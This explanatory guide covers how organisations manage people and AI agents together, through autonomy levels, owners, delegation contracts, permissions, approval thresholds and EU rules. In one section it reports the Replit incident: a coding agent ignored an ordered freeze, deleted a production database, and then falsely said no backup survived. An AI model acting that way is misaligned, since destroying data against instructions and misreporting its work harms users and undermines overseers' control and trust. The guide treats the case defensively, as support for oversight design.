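# Managing people and AI agents together: approval boundaries, escalation rules and limits on hidden power

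## What a manager answers for when agents do part of the work

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by sending messages, changing records or making payments. Specialists have not agreed on a stricter definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes most agents as planning, deciding and acting with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

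Most of the agents companies now adopt run on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. The model reads a request, plans a series of steps, calls a tool for each step, reads the result and continues until it reaches the goal or a rule stops it. Programs that approve payments have existed for much longer, but they applied fixed rules. An agent also handles cases for which nobody wrote a rule, which accounts for much of its usefulness and much of the difficulty of managing it.

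In a hybrid organisation, people and agents share the same workflows. Managers have to decide what each agent may do alone, what needs a person's approval, when work must go to someone more senior, and who can change those rules.

An invented retailer will make this concrete. It receives 4,000 refund requests a day. Refund agents read each customer's message, look up the order, compare the claim with the returns policy, pay or refuse, and write back. Human staff take the cases that the agents pass on and talk to customers who phone to complain. One support manager runs the whole department. The manager cannot read 4,000 cases a day. Yet when the finance director asks why the company refunded the same television twice, the question goes to the manager. (The retailer is an invention, so nothing that happens there counts as evidence.)

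### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, though people often use "powerful" and "autonomous" as if they meant the same thing. The action-space is the set of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow. Autonomy is how far the agent decides how to reach its goal without a person's involvement.

An agent can have a large action-space but little autonomy. IMDA's example is a software-engineering agent that can browse the web and read and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure. Another example is a refund agent that can pay any customer any amount, but a person must approve every payment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes the reverse, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background unsupervised.

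A manager changes an agent's action-space and its autonomy by different means. Removing a tool or a permission shrinks the action-space. If the refund agent has no tool for changing a customer's bank details, a fraudster can't trick it into changing them. Autonomy depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and where in the process a person is involved. IMDA advises organisations to use access controls rather than written instructions where they can, because an agent may fail to follow an instruction.

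Feng and colleagues argue that developers can decide how much autonomy an agent has independently of its capability, meaning how well it performs on tests. They can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a mediocre one run alone on a simple, narrow task. So a better model is not in itself a reason to stop involving a person.

IMDA sets out four levels of human involvement, adapted from a scheme by Feng and colleagues. The right-hand column applies these levels to the invented retailer.

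| Level | What the person does | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | The agent drafts each decision and a staff member approves it before anything happens |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can pause the agent or take over its work at any time | Agent and staff member share a case, and every payment waits for consent |
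| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures | The agent pays ordinary refunds, and those above a set amount wait |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing beforehand, but may audit afterwards | The agent pays or refuses every claim, and someone reads a sample of the log later |

Feng and colleagues have five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Singapore's list has no counterpart to the consultant, who gives preferences and direction while the agent leads, and who may have no way to take over directly. The two scales also differ at both ends. Feng and colleagues' operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help, whereas the person at Singapore's lowest level checks what the agent proposes. Their observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. Because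 "level four" could mean the approver on Feng and colleagues' scale or the observer, who is fourth on Singapore's list, a manager who buys agents should ask which scale a supplier is using.

Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. Most current agents are not fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions. It makes little sense to set one level for everything an agent does. The retailer's agents could answer "where is my refund?" without approval but still need consent before closing a customer's account.

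### Who does the work, who decides and who answers for it

Responsibility for a task lies with whoever carries it out. Authority is the right to decide. Accountability is the duty to justify the result and bear the consequences. In a small shop one person may have all of these. At the retailer they come apart: the agent carries out the refund, the company has given it authority to decide within limits, and the support manager answers for what it did. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for the agents' actions. An agent cannot lose its bonus or face a lawsuit, so accountability that a company "gives" to an agent has in practice gone nowhere. (How to divide the duties among named people is a task of its own.)

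Approval and escalation also need to be distinguished, because both put a case in front of a person. With approval, the agent decides what to do, asks for consent before acting, and continues with the case once it has an answer. With escalation, the agent passes the case to someone with more authority or knowledge because it meets a stated condition. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on an expensive sofa. The amount is above the limit, so a staff member consents and the agent pays. Now suppose a customer asks for a refund on a heater and mentions that it caught fire. If the agent sends that case for approval, the staff member sees a modest sum and an "approve" button, and will probably press it. The refund may well be correct, but the case should have been escalated to someone who could stop the sale of the heater.

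*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) examines how authority and accountability become separated in real workplaces. The researchers interviewed 16 workers in the United States for about 90 minutes each: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in a group they label management, which included restaurant crew as well as a recruiting director. All had used an AI system regularly for at least three months. The researchers asked who issued the decision in each case, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who suffered when it went wrong. They found the systems in three roles.

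As an assistant, the system made suggestions to doctors, who made the final decision. The doctors wanted to know when the software was likely to be unreliable, and experts wanted shorter explanations than trainees did. As an arbiter, the system made the decision and a person had to explain it. Automated underwriting software approved or refused loans, and bank staff told customers the outcome without knowing the reasons. One loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances, one approved and the other denied, and could only apologize. As a manager, the system set the default for everyone else. The recruiting director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending," whereas people could follow the system's schedule or recommendation without explaining why.

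Lee and colleagues call the underlying problem "accountability-authority asymmetry," meaning that workers stay accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority over those outcomes has shifted to the AI system. The problem was clearest among the bank staff.

A single refund department could contain all of these roles. An agent that drafts a reply for a staff member to edit is an assistant. When an agent refuses a refund and the customer phones, the person who answers is in the loan officer's position. That person needs reasons they can give the customer and a way to reopen the case. If the agents also sort the queue and choose which cases each staff member gets, they direct the staff's work, regardless of the formal job descriptions. Those staff need to see how the agents distribute cases over several weeks, for instance whether the same two people always get the abusive callers,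 and they need a manager with whom they can dispute it.

The study has limits as evidence about agents. Each role came mostly from one line of work, so Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the role or the trade produced the workers' complaints. The systems were scheduling, underwriting and decision-support software, most of it quite different from an agent with tools. The researchers published the design exercise from the same sessions in 2024, so the interviews date from that year or earlier. They did not interview the people who chose the systems, or any customers. Still, the bank clerk would be no better off with a more capable agent if it also gave no reasons.

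### What changes in the manager's work

A manager of people spends much of the week handing out work, answering questions and coaching. Managing agents involves less of this and more time specifying the work precisely, checking the results and making sure a person is responsible for the outcome. Some of the more detailed evidence on this shift comes from programming, where people started delegating to agents early.

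Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents, which write and change software from a description of the task. Each developer worked on a task from one of their own projects for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they supervise. Park and colleagues compared the results with Thomas Sheridan's five-stage account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots (plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn) and identified seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand and update assets.

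Planning came to include the initial teaching, because a plan in ordinary language already instructs the agent. Waiting became a separate stage, in which developers left an agent running and planned the next task or, as one admitted, watched YouTube. Review became separate from monitoring and took place after the work was finished, when developers looked for differences between what they had meant and what they got. Such differences arise because a plan never contains the whole intention, and the agent guesses the rest. The biggest departure from Sheridan is in the last stage, learning. His supervisor learns from experience, whereas the developers wrote the lesson into a file that the agent would read next time.

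Park and colleagues then applied the scheme to 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, with 12,912 comments. In the 30 threads they coded first, 366 of the 1,114 relevant passages concerned review, 230 concerned reusable instructions and similar assets, 204 concerned planning, and only 73 concerned watching an agent at work. These figures count what developers discussed, in threads the researchers had picked because they were rich in such discussion, and do not measure hours worked. The developers described listing what the agent must not touch and defining "done" explicitly in the plan to reduce later corrections. Some had one agent check another's work. They also worried about losing their understanding of software they no longer wrote, and a few kept doing some of the difficult parts themselves for that reason.

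For the support manager, planning means writing the returns policy precisely enough for an agent to apply it to odd cases. The manager has to define what counts as damage, whether a photograph is enough proof, and what the agent must never promise. Review means reading finished decisions. Suppose a reviewer discovers that the agents treat "arrived late" as "never arrived". Correcting one refund fixes only that case, while correcting the instruction changes every later case of the kind. The manager therefore coaches agents by editing their instructions. Anyone who can edit those instructions has a good deal of real authority, meaning effective control over what is decided, whatever their place on the organisation chart.

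The parallel with programming is limited because a developer can run code against a set of tests, but no test can establish whether a customer is telling the truth about a parcel arriving broken. Park and colleagues concede that goals are often vaguer outside software and that automatic checks are not always available. They report that developers believe careful planning reduces later correction, but they did not measure whether it does.

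Staff also have to learn how to check AI work. In ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*, Alexander Feick of the security company eSentire calls this skill "delegation with verification". His firm and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, analysed a ten-month trial in which 45 security analysts put more than 3,000 questions to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Only 4% of the questions asked for an explicit recommendation; the analysts mostly wanted help reading evidence and made the judgements themselves. Feick says they had to learn to break work into pieces small enough to verify, ask for evidence and alternatives instead of conclusions, and notice when the model was confident and wrong. The model answered questions and took no actions, so the trial is better evidence about the habit of checking than about supervising agents.

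Comparisons with familiar working relationships can help a manager, up to a point. *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) lists five ways people approach an agent: as a tool, an intern, a service provider, a teammate or an expert. The intern and the service provider are the most useful comparisons for a refund department.

Managing an agent like an intern means giving it context, inspecting its work closely, correcting it and gradually widening its duties. Ferrazzi and Smith see a risk of micromanagement in this model, with time wasted on checking work that the agent already does reliably. The comparison suits the first weeks with a new agent, but it misleads about learning and scale. Unlike an intern, an agent carries a correction into the next case only if the correction is added to its instructions, its memory or its model. An intern who misreads the policy spoils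 a day's worth of one person's cases, while a wrong line in the refund agents' shared instructions can spoil thousands.

With a service provider, the manager defines the outcome, scope, standards, decision rights and conditions for escalation, and leaves the method to the provider. This is closer to the manager's situation with 4,000 requests a day. Ferrazzi and Smith warn against handing over an outcome without keeping enough sight of how it is achieved. The comparison also fails on liability. An outside contractor may owe damages under its contract, but an agent has no such contract, so the retailer bears the loss unless its contract with the supplier shifts it.

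The label given to an agent affects how well people check its work. Ferrazzi and Smith cite research by Emma Wiles of Boston University, who found that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work supposedly came from an "AI employee" than when it supposedly came from a chatbot. Ferrazzi and Smith conclude that companies should keep the language of teammates and take it more seriously. A manager could just as reasonably conclude from the same finding that a name like "refund software" is safer.

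*The Emerging Agentic Enterprise*, by Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, goes further and seems to overstate the case when it argues that traditional management frameworks will no longer work, because an agent is both a tool and a worker. Sheridan's scheme, made for autopilots and robots, needed rearranging for coding agents, but most of it still applied. Written standards, spending limits and spot checks also predate agents. With agents, though, a manager can no longer rely on a subordinate's common sense in cases the written standard doesn't cover.

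### A separate job, or part of every manager's job

There are two views about who should do this specifying and checking. In the *Harvard Business Review* article *To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers*, Srinivasan and Wei (2026) propose a new role, the agent manager, who is responsible for how agents learn, collaborate, perform and work safely alongside people. They compare the role to the product manager, a job that arose with the software industry.

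PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight* explains the agent manager's purpose and duties in more detail. When an agent makes a bad decision, the developer, the business unit, the IT department and the risk managers can each blame another. The agent manager would address this by setting measures tied to business results, monitoring outputs for accuracy and bias, auditing decisions against policy, and overseeing retraining when an agent's performance drifts. The article relies on argument and examples and, despite its headline, does not compare productivity with and without such a manager.

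Microsoft expects everyone "from interns to the C-suite" to become an "agent boss" with their own set of agents, although it allows that companies might also need new roles to track agents' performance and lead their deployment. *Manager Who Had to Onboard a Nonemployee* (2026), a blog essay, takes the same view and gives an example close to that of the retailer, in which a customer support manager decides which cases an agent can resolve and which need a person.

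Microsoft's own figures only modestly support this view. In its survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, reported by HR Leader, 36% of leaders expected managing agents to become part of their teams' work within five years. This is a 2025 forecast, not a count of people already doing the work.

Some of the support for both positions comes from people with a commercial interest in agents. Srinivasan teaches at Harvard Business School, but Wei works for Salesforce, which sells agents and the dashboards for managing them, and their article draws on Salesforce's experience. Microsoft also sells agents and management tools. Beam AI's *What Is an Agent Manager?* endorses the new job and adds that the customers who get the most from agents all have someone accountable for them, but Beam AI is a vendor describing its own customers. Ferrazzi and Smith illustrate the service-provider comparison with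 the chief executive of Rivio.ai, a start-up that builds procurement agents. The claims may still be true, and vendors do see many deployments. But vendors gain if customers believe that agents are manageable and that managing them requires a product, so their claims deserve less weight than the two academic studies, even though those studies are small.

The choice between a department's own manager and a specialist is probably less stark than either side makes it. A support manager knows which refusals will lose a good customer, and a specialist knows how to test a change to the instructions before it reaches 4,000 people. A company with agents in one department may find one person who knows both, while a company with agents in twenty will want specialists. But once the specialist's job exists, department heads may start to treat bad refunds as the agent manager's problem, which reopens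 the gap that the job was supposed to close. Julia Bersin, a human-resources analyst, says in *To best manage AI, bone up on “policy fluency”*, an interview published by the software vendor Freshworks, that the organisation chart should show who oversees an agent, whether that is the department's leader or someone else on the team. Many companies have not yet made this clear. ITPro reports that when Asana, which makes work-management software, surveyed 2,025 office workers in the United States and Britain in 2025, a third did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI.

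## Naming an owner and writing down what an agent may do

The first step is to list the company's agents, because staff can find out whom to contact about an agent only if the company knows that it exists. Employees without technical training can now build automations from menus and forms. Holmström (2026) points out in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* that they may give software the power to send messages or change records without realising that they have delegated anything.

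IMDA recommends a central system to issue and track every agent's identity and permissions. Each agent should have its own identity, and the log should record whether it acted independently or on behalf of a particular user. If the retailer's refund agents use a clerk's account to pay 900 refunds on a Sunday, the records will attribute those refunds to the clerk. The system should also cover agents that come inside purchased software. The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, confines such agents to the supplier's own product by default, because they may not have been tested across several systems.

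Next, each agent on the list needs an owner, a named person who answers for its results and has the power to change or stop it. IMDA would let a company tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. That is too loose for ownership, because a department doesn't give staff a specific person to call at night, and a supervising agent needs an owner too. Holmström gives the job to the manager of the workflow, who is closest to the consequences. At the retailer this is the support manager, since the engineer who built the agents can't judge whether a refusal was reasonable. The entry also needs to name a deputy for when the owner is away.

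### The delegation contract

The owner then writes a mandate, a record of what the agent is for, what it may do, when it must stop and who answers for it. Holmström, a professor of information systems at Umeå University, has published a detailed template that he calls a delegation contract. The contract is an internal authorisation and has no legal force between the company and the agent.

His argument for it starts from the fact that AI systems can do well at one task and badly at a similar one. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which GPT-4 made management consultants faster and better at some tasks but less accurate on another that looked similar. Success at one step of a job is therefore weak evidence of success at the next. An agent in a billing department might be able to read an account, draft a reply, send it and waive a fee, all from the same screen. Holmström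 wants a separate decision about each of these powers, so that an agent that drafts letters doesn't start sending them just because someone added a button.

The template opens with the contract's version and dates, the workflow, the business unit, the owner, and the versions of the model, tools and data sources. It also records one of three levels of autonomy, followed by eleven more fields. At the advisory level, the agent drafts and a person acts. Under "conditional automation", the agent performs narrow actions after specified checks pass. Under "delegated execution", it completes a class of routine actions without prior approval.

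- **Objective.** The task, the expected result and the limits of acceptable performance. "Help with customer support" is too broad, in Holmström's view. Drafting replies to billing questions from approved articles is closer.
- **Authorised actions.** His billing agent may send a standard message about the status of an invoice and update the code that routes a case.
- **Prohibited actions.** The same agent may not waive fees, alter payment terms, close hardship complaints or make legal statements.
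- **Permissions.** Six boxes to tick: reading records, filling in fields, triggering steps in a workflow, communicating outside the company, committing money and changing master data (core records such as customer files).
- **Evidence requirements.** What must exist before the agent acts, for instance an invoice that matches the ledger.
- **Escalation triggers.** Contradictory records, for instance, or a mention of hardship.
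- **Monitoring and logging.** What the system records, how long the company keeps it and who audits it.
- **Performance thresholds.** The results that justify leaving the agent's authority in place.
- **Risk boundaries.** The most damage the agent could do, by money, type of customer, type of record or country.
- **Revocation.** Who may suspend the agent, by what mechanism and after what kind of incident.
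- **Review.** How often someone reconsiders the contract, and which changes force an earlier review.

The accountable manager and a business owner sign every contract. A technical reviewer also signs if the agent can use tools or change records, and a risk, legal or security reviewer signs for anything above the advisory level. Holmström requires a contract when output can become an action of the organisation without substantial rework by a person, but not for brainstorming or one-off drafts. For safety-critical or irreversible work, he also calls for further testing and formal controls.

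Holmström's article is conceptual. He argues for the template's benefits but reports no trial in which a company used it. One practical flaw is that the template has separate lines for a workflow owner, an accountable manager and a responsible business owner. If three people fill those lines, each can assume that another is watching the agent. It should list one person as owner and the others as reviewers.

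### A mandate for the refund agents

The retailer could fit its mandate on a page. All the figures here are invented.

| Entry | What the mandate contains | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The support manager, by name, and a named deputy | The central list accepts no agent without both names |
| Purpose | Decide refund requests for online orders under the current returns policy | The queue sends the agents no other cases |
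| May do | Read orders and delivery records, refund up to €100 to the original card, refuse, reply | Read-only access to orders; the payment system holds larger sums for a person's consent |
| May not do | Change bank details, close accounts, promise compensation | The agents have no tool for the first two; a filter and a daily sample check the replies |
| Proof before payment | The order belongs to the customer, and nobody has refunded the item before | The payment system checks both |
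| Must pass on | Injury, fire, suspected fraud, conflicting records | A word filter catches some cases; the rest depend on the agents' instructions |
| Total limit | €150,000 a day | The payment system stops at the limit and alerts the owner |
| Acceptable error | Two wrong decisions in 100 | Staff check a weekly sample |
| Log | Message, evidence, policy version, decision, amount | Separate software writes the log, and the agents cannot edit it |
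| Stop | Owner, deputy or duty supervisor, at any time | One switch cuts off the agents' access and sends requests to staff |
| End | 31 January 2027, or earlier if the model, instructions or policy change | The agents' login keys expire |

The total limit guards against repeated mistakes, which a cap on each refund does little to contain. At €100 each, 4,000 wrong refunds in a day would cost €400,000. At 4,000 decisions a day, a 2% error rate means 80 wrong decisions, and the manager ought to know that number before signing.

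The right-hand column took more thought than the middle one. An instruction to "check for earlier refunds" would not always prevent a double refund like the one the company made for the television. If a customer sends two messages and two agents open them at the same moment, both agents will find no earlier refund and pay. The payment system can prevent this by checking for an earlier refund and recording the new one in a single step, so that the second payment fails.

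### Turning the mandate into permissions

IMDA generally prefers access controls to instructions. Different users tend to write different instructions, whereas a control in the connected system applies to every agent in the same way. Engineers should therefore build any fixed sequence the agent must follow into the workflow. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, so a support manager who may not change bank details could not authorise an agent to do it.

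Permission settings cannot enforce some limits, such as a ban on promising compensation in an email. IMDA accepts that a model may be the best way to detect harms that are hard to define by rules, and it advises adding monitoring or human review where a limit is unreliable. The mandate should identify the limits that permission settings cannot enforce, because the owner has to watch them more closely.

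A limit that exists only in an agent's instructions can fail, as one did in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with a coding agent from the software company Replit. His company's own account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, describes how the agent deleted the production database, which held live data, after nine days of work. The database contained 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, given eleven warnings in capital letters.

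After running queries that returned nothing, the agent executed destructive commands. It then told Lemkin that no earlier version of the database survived, but this was false, and SaaStr got its data back. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) describes screenshots Lemkin posted in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked". The agent's statement is poor evidence of why it ran the commands, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation that does not match how it reached its output.

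The configuration explains more. The agent had direct access to the live database because the app used the same database for development and real data. SaaStr admits it had never imagined this. It also found that nobody could enforce a freeze on Replit at the time. Lemkin could tell the agent to stop making changes, but nothing in the system would block them.

Replit responded by changing its configuration. Within 72 hours, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that development and production would have separate databases. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) also reported the planned safeguards. Replit added one-click restoration, gave the agent access to the company's documentation on backups, and introduced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted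 that the planning mode was an enforceable freeze.

According to Replit's current documentation, *Development and production*, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. The agent's changes can still reach production when the user publishes a new version of an app, because changes to the structure of the development database carry over. Removing a column in development also removes its data in production. Replit flags changes that could lose data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval, but the database's owner still has to read the warning.

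SaaStr was the injured customer and Replit the supplier, so both had an interest in how the incident was described. But they agree that the lack of separate databases was a problem, since Replit changed the arrangement after SaaStr blamed it. With separate databases, the same commands would have destroyed test data instead.

Permissions should also expire. Holmström's template includes a date for the next review, but nothing in it stops the agent if the review is missed. IMDA recommends authority that lasts only for a set time or a single session. In its case study of Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, the human resources director issues the payroll agent a digital authorisation before each monthly payroll run, valid for that cycle only. It specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer, and the hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The retailer can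 copy the idea without special hardware by putting an expiry date on the refund agents' login keys. Without one, the agents could go on working under a policy that nobody has read for two years. If the keys expire on 31 January and nobody renews them, refunds will queue for staff to clear, and the manager will notice quickly.

### Dividing the duties

The owner answers for the agent's results but can't do all the work. IMDA's illustration divides the work among several groups. Senior decision makers, who may include department heads, set the goals, the permitted uses, the limits on data and the approach to risk. Product teams design, build, test and monitor the agent and teach people to use it. Cybersecurity teams set the basic protections and regularly attack the system to find its weaknesses. Users attend training, follow the rules and report faults promptly.

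None of these groups owns a particular agent. In IMDA's case study of the professional services firm PwC Singapore, that role belongs to a "use case owner". PwC's agents draft research sections for internal reports. The use case owner confirms that this use of agents meets a real need and remains accountable for responsible use and human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, a unit called AI Factory builds the application and manages model changes, and the staff who asked for a draft check it before relying on it.

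A contract with an outside supplier has to settle who provides security, data protection and any guarantee of performance. IMDA suggests asking the supplier for access keys with a narrow scope, an identity for each agent and logs of the tools it has used. If the supplier can't provide these, the company can look for another supplier or limit what the agent does, for example by keeping it away from sensitive data.

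Even a sensible division leaves gaps, which tend to appear when something changes. Suppose the retailer cuts its returns period from 60 days to 30. The legal department publishes the new policy but does not tell the engineers who maintain the agents' instructions, so the agents keep paying refunds under the old rule. Or suppose the supplier replaces the model. The engineers see no fault because the software runs normally, and the support manager notices only weeks later that complaints have risen. If staff report strange refusals to the IT helpdesk, it may close their tickets because nothing has broken.

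Agents with different owners can also conflict, even when each stays within its mandate. In IMDA's example, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. The two owners need a common superior to decide which goal takes priority, and both mandates should name that person.

Going through events and writing a name beside each is more useful than a chart of teams, which won't reveal most of these gaps. The names show who updates the instructions when the policy changes, who retests the agents when the supplier changes the model, and who reads staff reports about bad decisions. Holmström likewise ties a review of the contract to incidents and to changes in the model, data, workflow and policy.

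### Blame without control

A company can complete all this paperwork and still appoint an owner who has no control over the agent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where an automated system fails and the nearest human operator takes the blame, despite having had little control over what happened. The operator protects the reputation of the technology and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

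Lemkin's position shows how easily this could happen. He had the authority to order a freeze but no way to enforce it. If he had been a junior employee, his manager might well have asked why he let the agent delete the database. Holmström describes a slower way for this to happen. When an agent does the first analysis, people earlier in the process check less, and people later in it assume someone has already checked. They remain formally accountable while becoming less involved and finding it harder to intervene.

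An agent's owner should be someone who is able to prevent it from causing harm. They need to know that something is going wrong before the damage is done, have enough free time in their working day to respond, and have the power to stop the agent. Someone who lacks any of these could not have prevented the harm, however careful they were, and blaming them will not stop it from happening again.

If requests arrive evenly around the clock, the retailer's agents make about 167 decisions an hour. Suppose a supervisor spots a faulty instruction at once but has to ask the IT department to switch the agents off, and IT takes four hours. The agents will make nearly 670 more decisions in that time because the supervisor knows about the problem but lacks the power to stop it. A manager who can switch the agents off may still act too late if the figures arrive only the next morning, when the agents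 could have made 4,000 more decisions.

The owner's power to stop the agents also depends on what happens afterwards. If nobody can take over the queue and the manager's bonus depends on response times, the manager will hesitate to use the switch. That is why the mandate sends requests to staff when the agents are off, even though staff will clear them far more slowly. The company should rehearse this by having the owner stop the agents on a quiet morning and timing how long it takes. If the owner fails the test, whoever designed the arrangement should either supply what is missing or become accountable instead.

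### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains part of this test, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the duty between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it. VDE, a German engineering association, likewise says that the provider implements the technical side of oversight and the deployer assigns people to carry it out.

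Article 26(2) governs that assignment. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the text, which requires deployers to choose natural persons with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A department or another agent would not qualify. Authority corresponds to the power to stop the agent, and competence and training help a person understand the information they receive. The list does not mention time, although "support" arguably includes it. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that this year's amendment of the Act left this wording unchanged.

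The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties days before they would have started to apply on 2 August. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*.

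An agent that only decides refunds for a shop probably falls outside these categories. That could change if the retailer also used its agents to assess staff, or to allocate work based on individual employees' behaviour, because employment is on the list. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that the classification depends on a system's purpose and actual use, and that few companies have an approved written explanation of their choice. It also finds that companies assume an organisation chart is enough to prove human oversight. The retailer could record its classification and reasons in the mandate, and check them again whenever the agents get a new task.

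## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

The retailer's mandate sets an approval threshold of €100 for refunds. Its agents can issue refunds up to that amount alone, and the payment system holds larger ones until a staff member approves them. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, proposed that firms require human approval for agents' high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). The proposal is not binding, and firms that follow it would still have to choose their own thresholds.

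Having a person approve every action would avoid the choice but lose most of the benefit of using agents. If each check takes three minutes, 4,000 requests a day would take 200 hours to check. The retailer would again need a refund department, with 25 people working eight-hour shifts to review the agents' drafts.

### What makes an action risky

The size of the possible loss is a poor guide by itself, although it is the easiest feature to turn into a rule, because a large loss can be easier to undo than a small one. IMDA lists reversibility as one of the main factors in an agent's risk, along with the scope of its actions and its autonomy. If the retailer issues €300 of store credit by mistake, it can cancel the credit until the customer spends it, but if it sends €300 to a card, it may have to ask the customer to return the money. It also cannot recall an email in which it admits causing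 a fire.

Being able to undo an action therefore helps only if someone notices the mistake while it can still be undone. A company can sometimes build in more time. rfxn describes a server-security tool that makes some defensive changes immediately, then notifies the operator, who has 15 minutes to veto them. The operator must explicitly approve each destructive action, such as cleaning out files, and the tool writes a backup first. The retailer could hold small refunds until six each evening, so that a staff member who spots a mistake at noon can still cancel the payment.

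Reach is the number of people, records or systems that one action affects. A clumsy reply to one customer is a small problem, but the same wording in a template that every agent uses will go to thousands of customers. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor that replied to the FSB's consultation, suggests classifying agent systems partly by how they connect to other systems and how fast an error would spread.

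Novelty matters because the agents' record covers only the kinds of cases they have already handled. If the retailer starts selling electric bicycles, a low error rate on headphone refunds is weak evidence that the agents will handle refunds for cracked batteries correctly.

Some losses never appear in the company's accounts. When an agent wrongly refuses a €90 refund, the retailer is €90 better off and the customer €90 worse off. A manager who counts only the company's money will guard payments carefully but let agents refuse claims freely. Losses to customers and anyone else outside the company belong in the calculation too.

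### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong and L the loss if it is, counting only what nobody can undo. Without a review, the expected loss, meaning the average over many similar actions, is p × L. A reviewer stops some share of the wrong actions. Call that share the catch rate, q. The expected loss with a review is then (1 − q) × p × L, so the review saves q × p × L. If it costs c, including the cost of the delay, it pays when

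q × p × L > c

Dividing both sides by q × p gives the threshold for review, L > c ÷ (q × p). Each of the features above affects L or p. Reach and harm to outsiders increase L, reversibility reduces it, and novelty makes p higher or at least less certain.

Suppose the retailer's agents get 1% of payments wrong and a reviewer catches half of the errors. Each check takes three minutes of the reviewer's time, which costs €1.50, and the delay costs another €0.50 because some customers phone to ask where their money is. The threshold above which a check is worth its cost is €2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.01), or €400. Checking a €200 refund saves only €1 on average, which is less than the €2 cost, while checking a €1,000 refund saves €5.

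The €400 threshold applies to the loss, which may differ from the refund. If the retailer usually recovers half of what it pays out by mistake, a €600 refund puts only €300 at risk, and the threshold for the refund rises to €800.

Reviewers also stop payments that were correct. If a reviewer wrongly refuses a share f of good actions, and each wrong refusal costs G, a review pays only when

q × p × L > c + f × (1 − p) × G

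If the reviewers refuse 2% of valid refunds, and each refusal costs €50 in trouble for the customer and lost future sales, every review costs about €1 more and the threshold rises from €400 to about €600. The extra cost falls on honest customers as well as the company, which will miss it if it tracks only fraud losses.

### When the reviewers are weak

The formula has the awkward consequence that the worse reviewers are at catching errors, the fewer payments they should review. In one experiment, people caught only 13.6% of the errors they were shown. If q is 0.136 and everything else in the simpler formula stays the same, the threshold rises from €400 to about €1,470.

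A €1,000 refund with no review has an expected loss of €10. The reviewer who catches half of the errors reduces the total cost to €7, made up of €5 in remaining losses and €2 for the review. With the weak reviewer, the total is €10.64, so the review costs more than it saves. The payment itself is still as risky as it was before, and a manager who concludes that refunds under €1,470 are safe has misread the result.

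Often the answer is a better check, even an expensive one. Suppose a reviewer phones the warehouse to confirm that the returned item has arrived, and each call costs €5 and catches 90% of errors. That check is worth its cost for claims above about €560. A cheap automated check can be worth running on almost every claim. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends an automated filter that removes actions that break policy before reviewers see them, so people spend their time on the ambiguous cases. The invented figures below show how much the threshold varies with the check and the type of claim.

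| Check | Share of actions that are wrong (p) | Catch rate (q) | Cost (c) | Pays when the loss is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviewer, all refunds | 1% | 0.5 | €2 | €400 |
| Weak reviewer, all refunds | 1% | 0.136 | €2 | about €1,470 |
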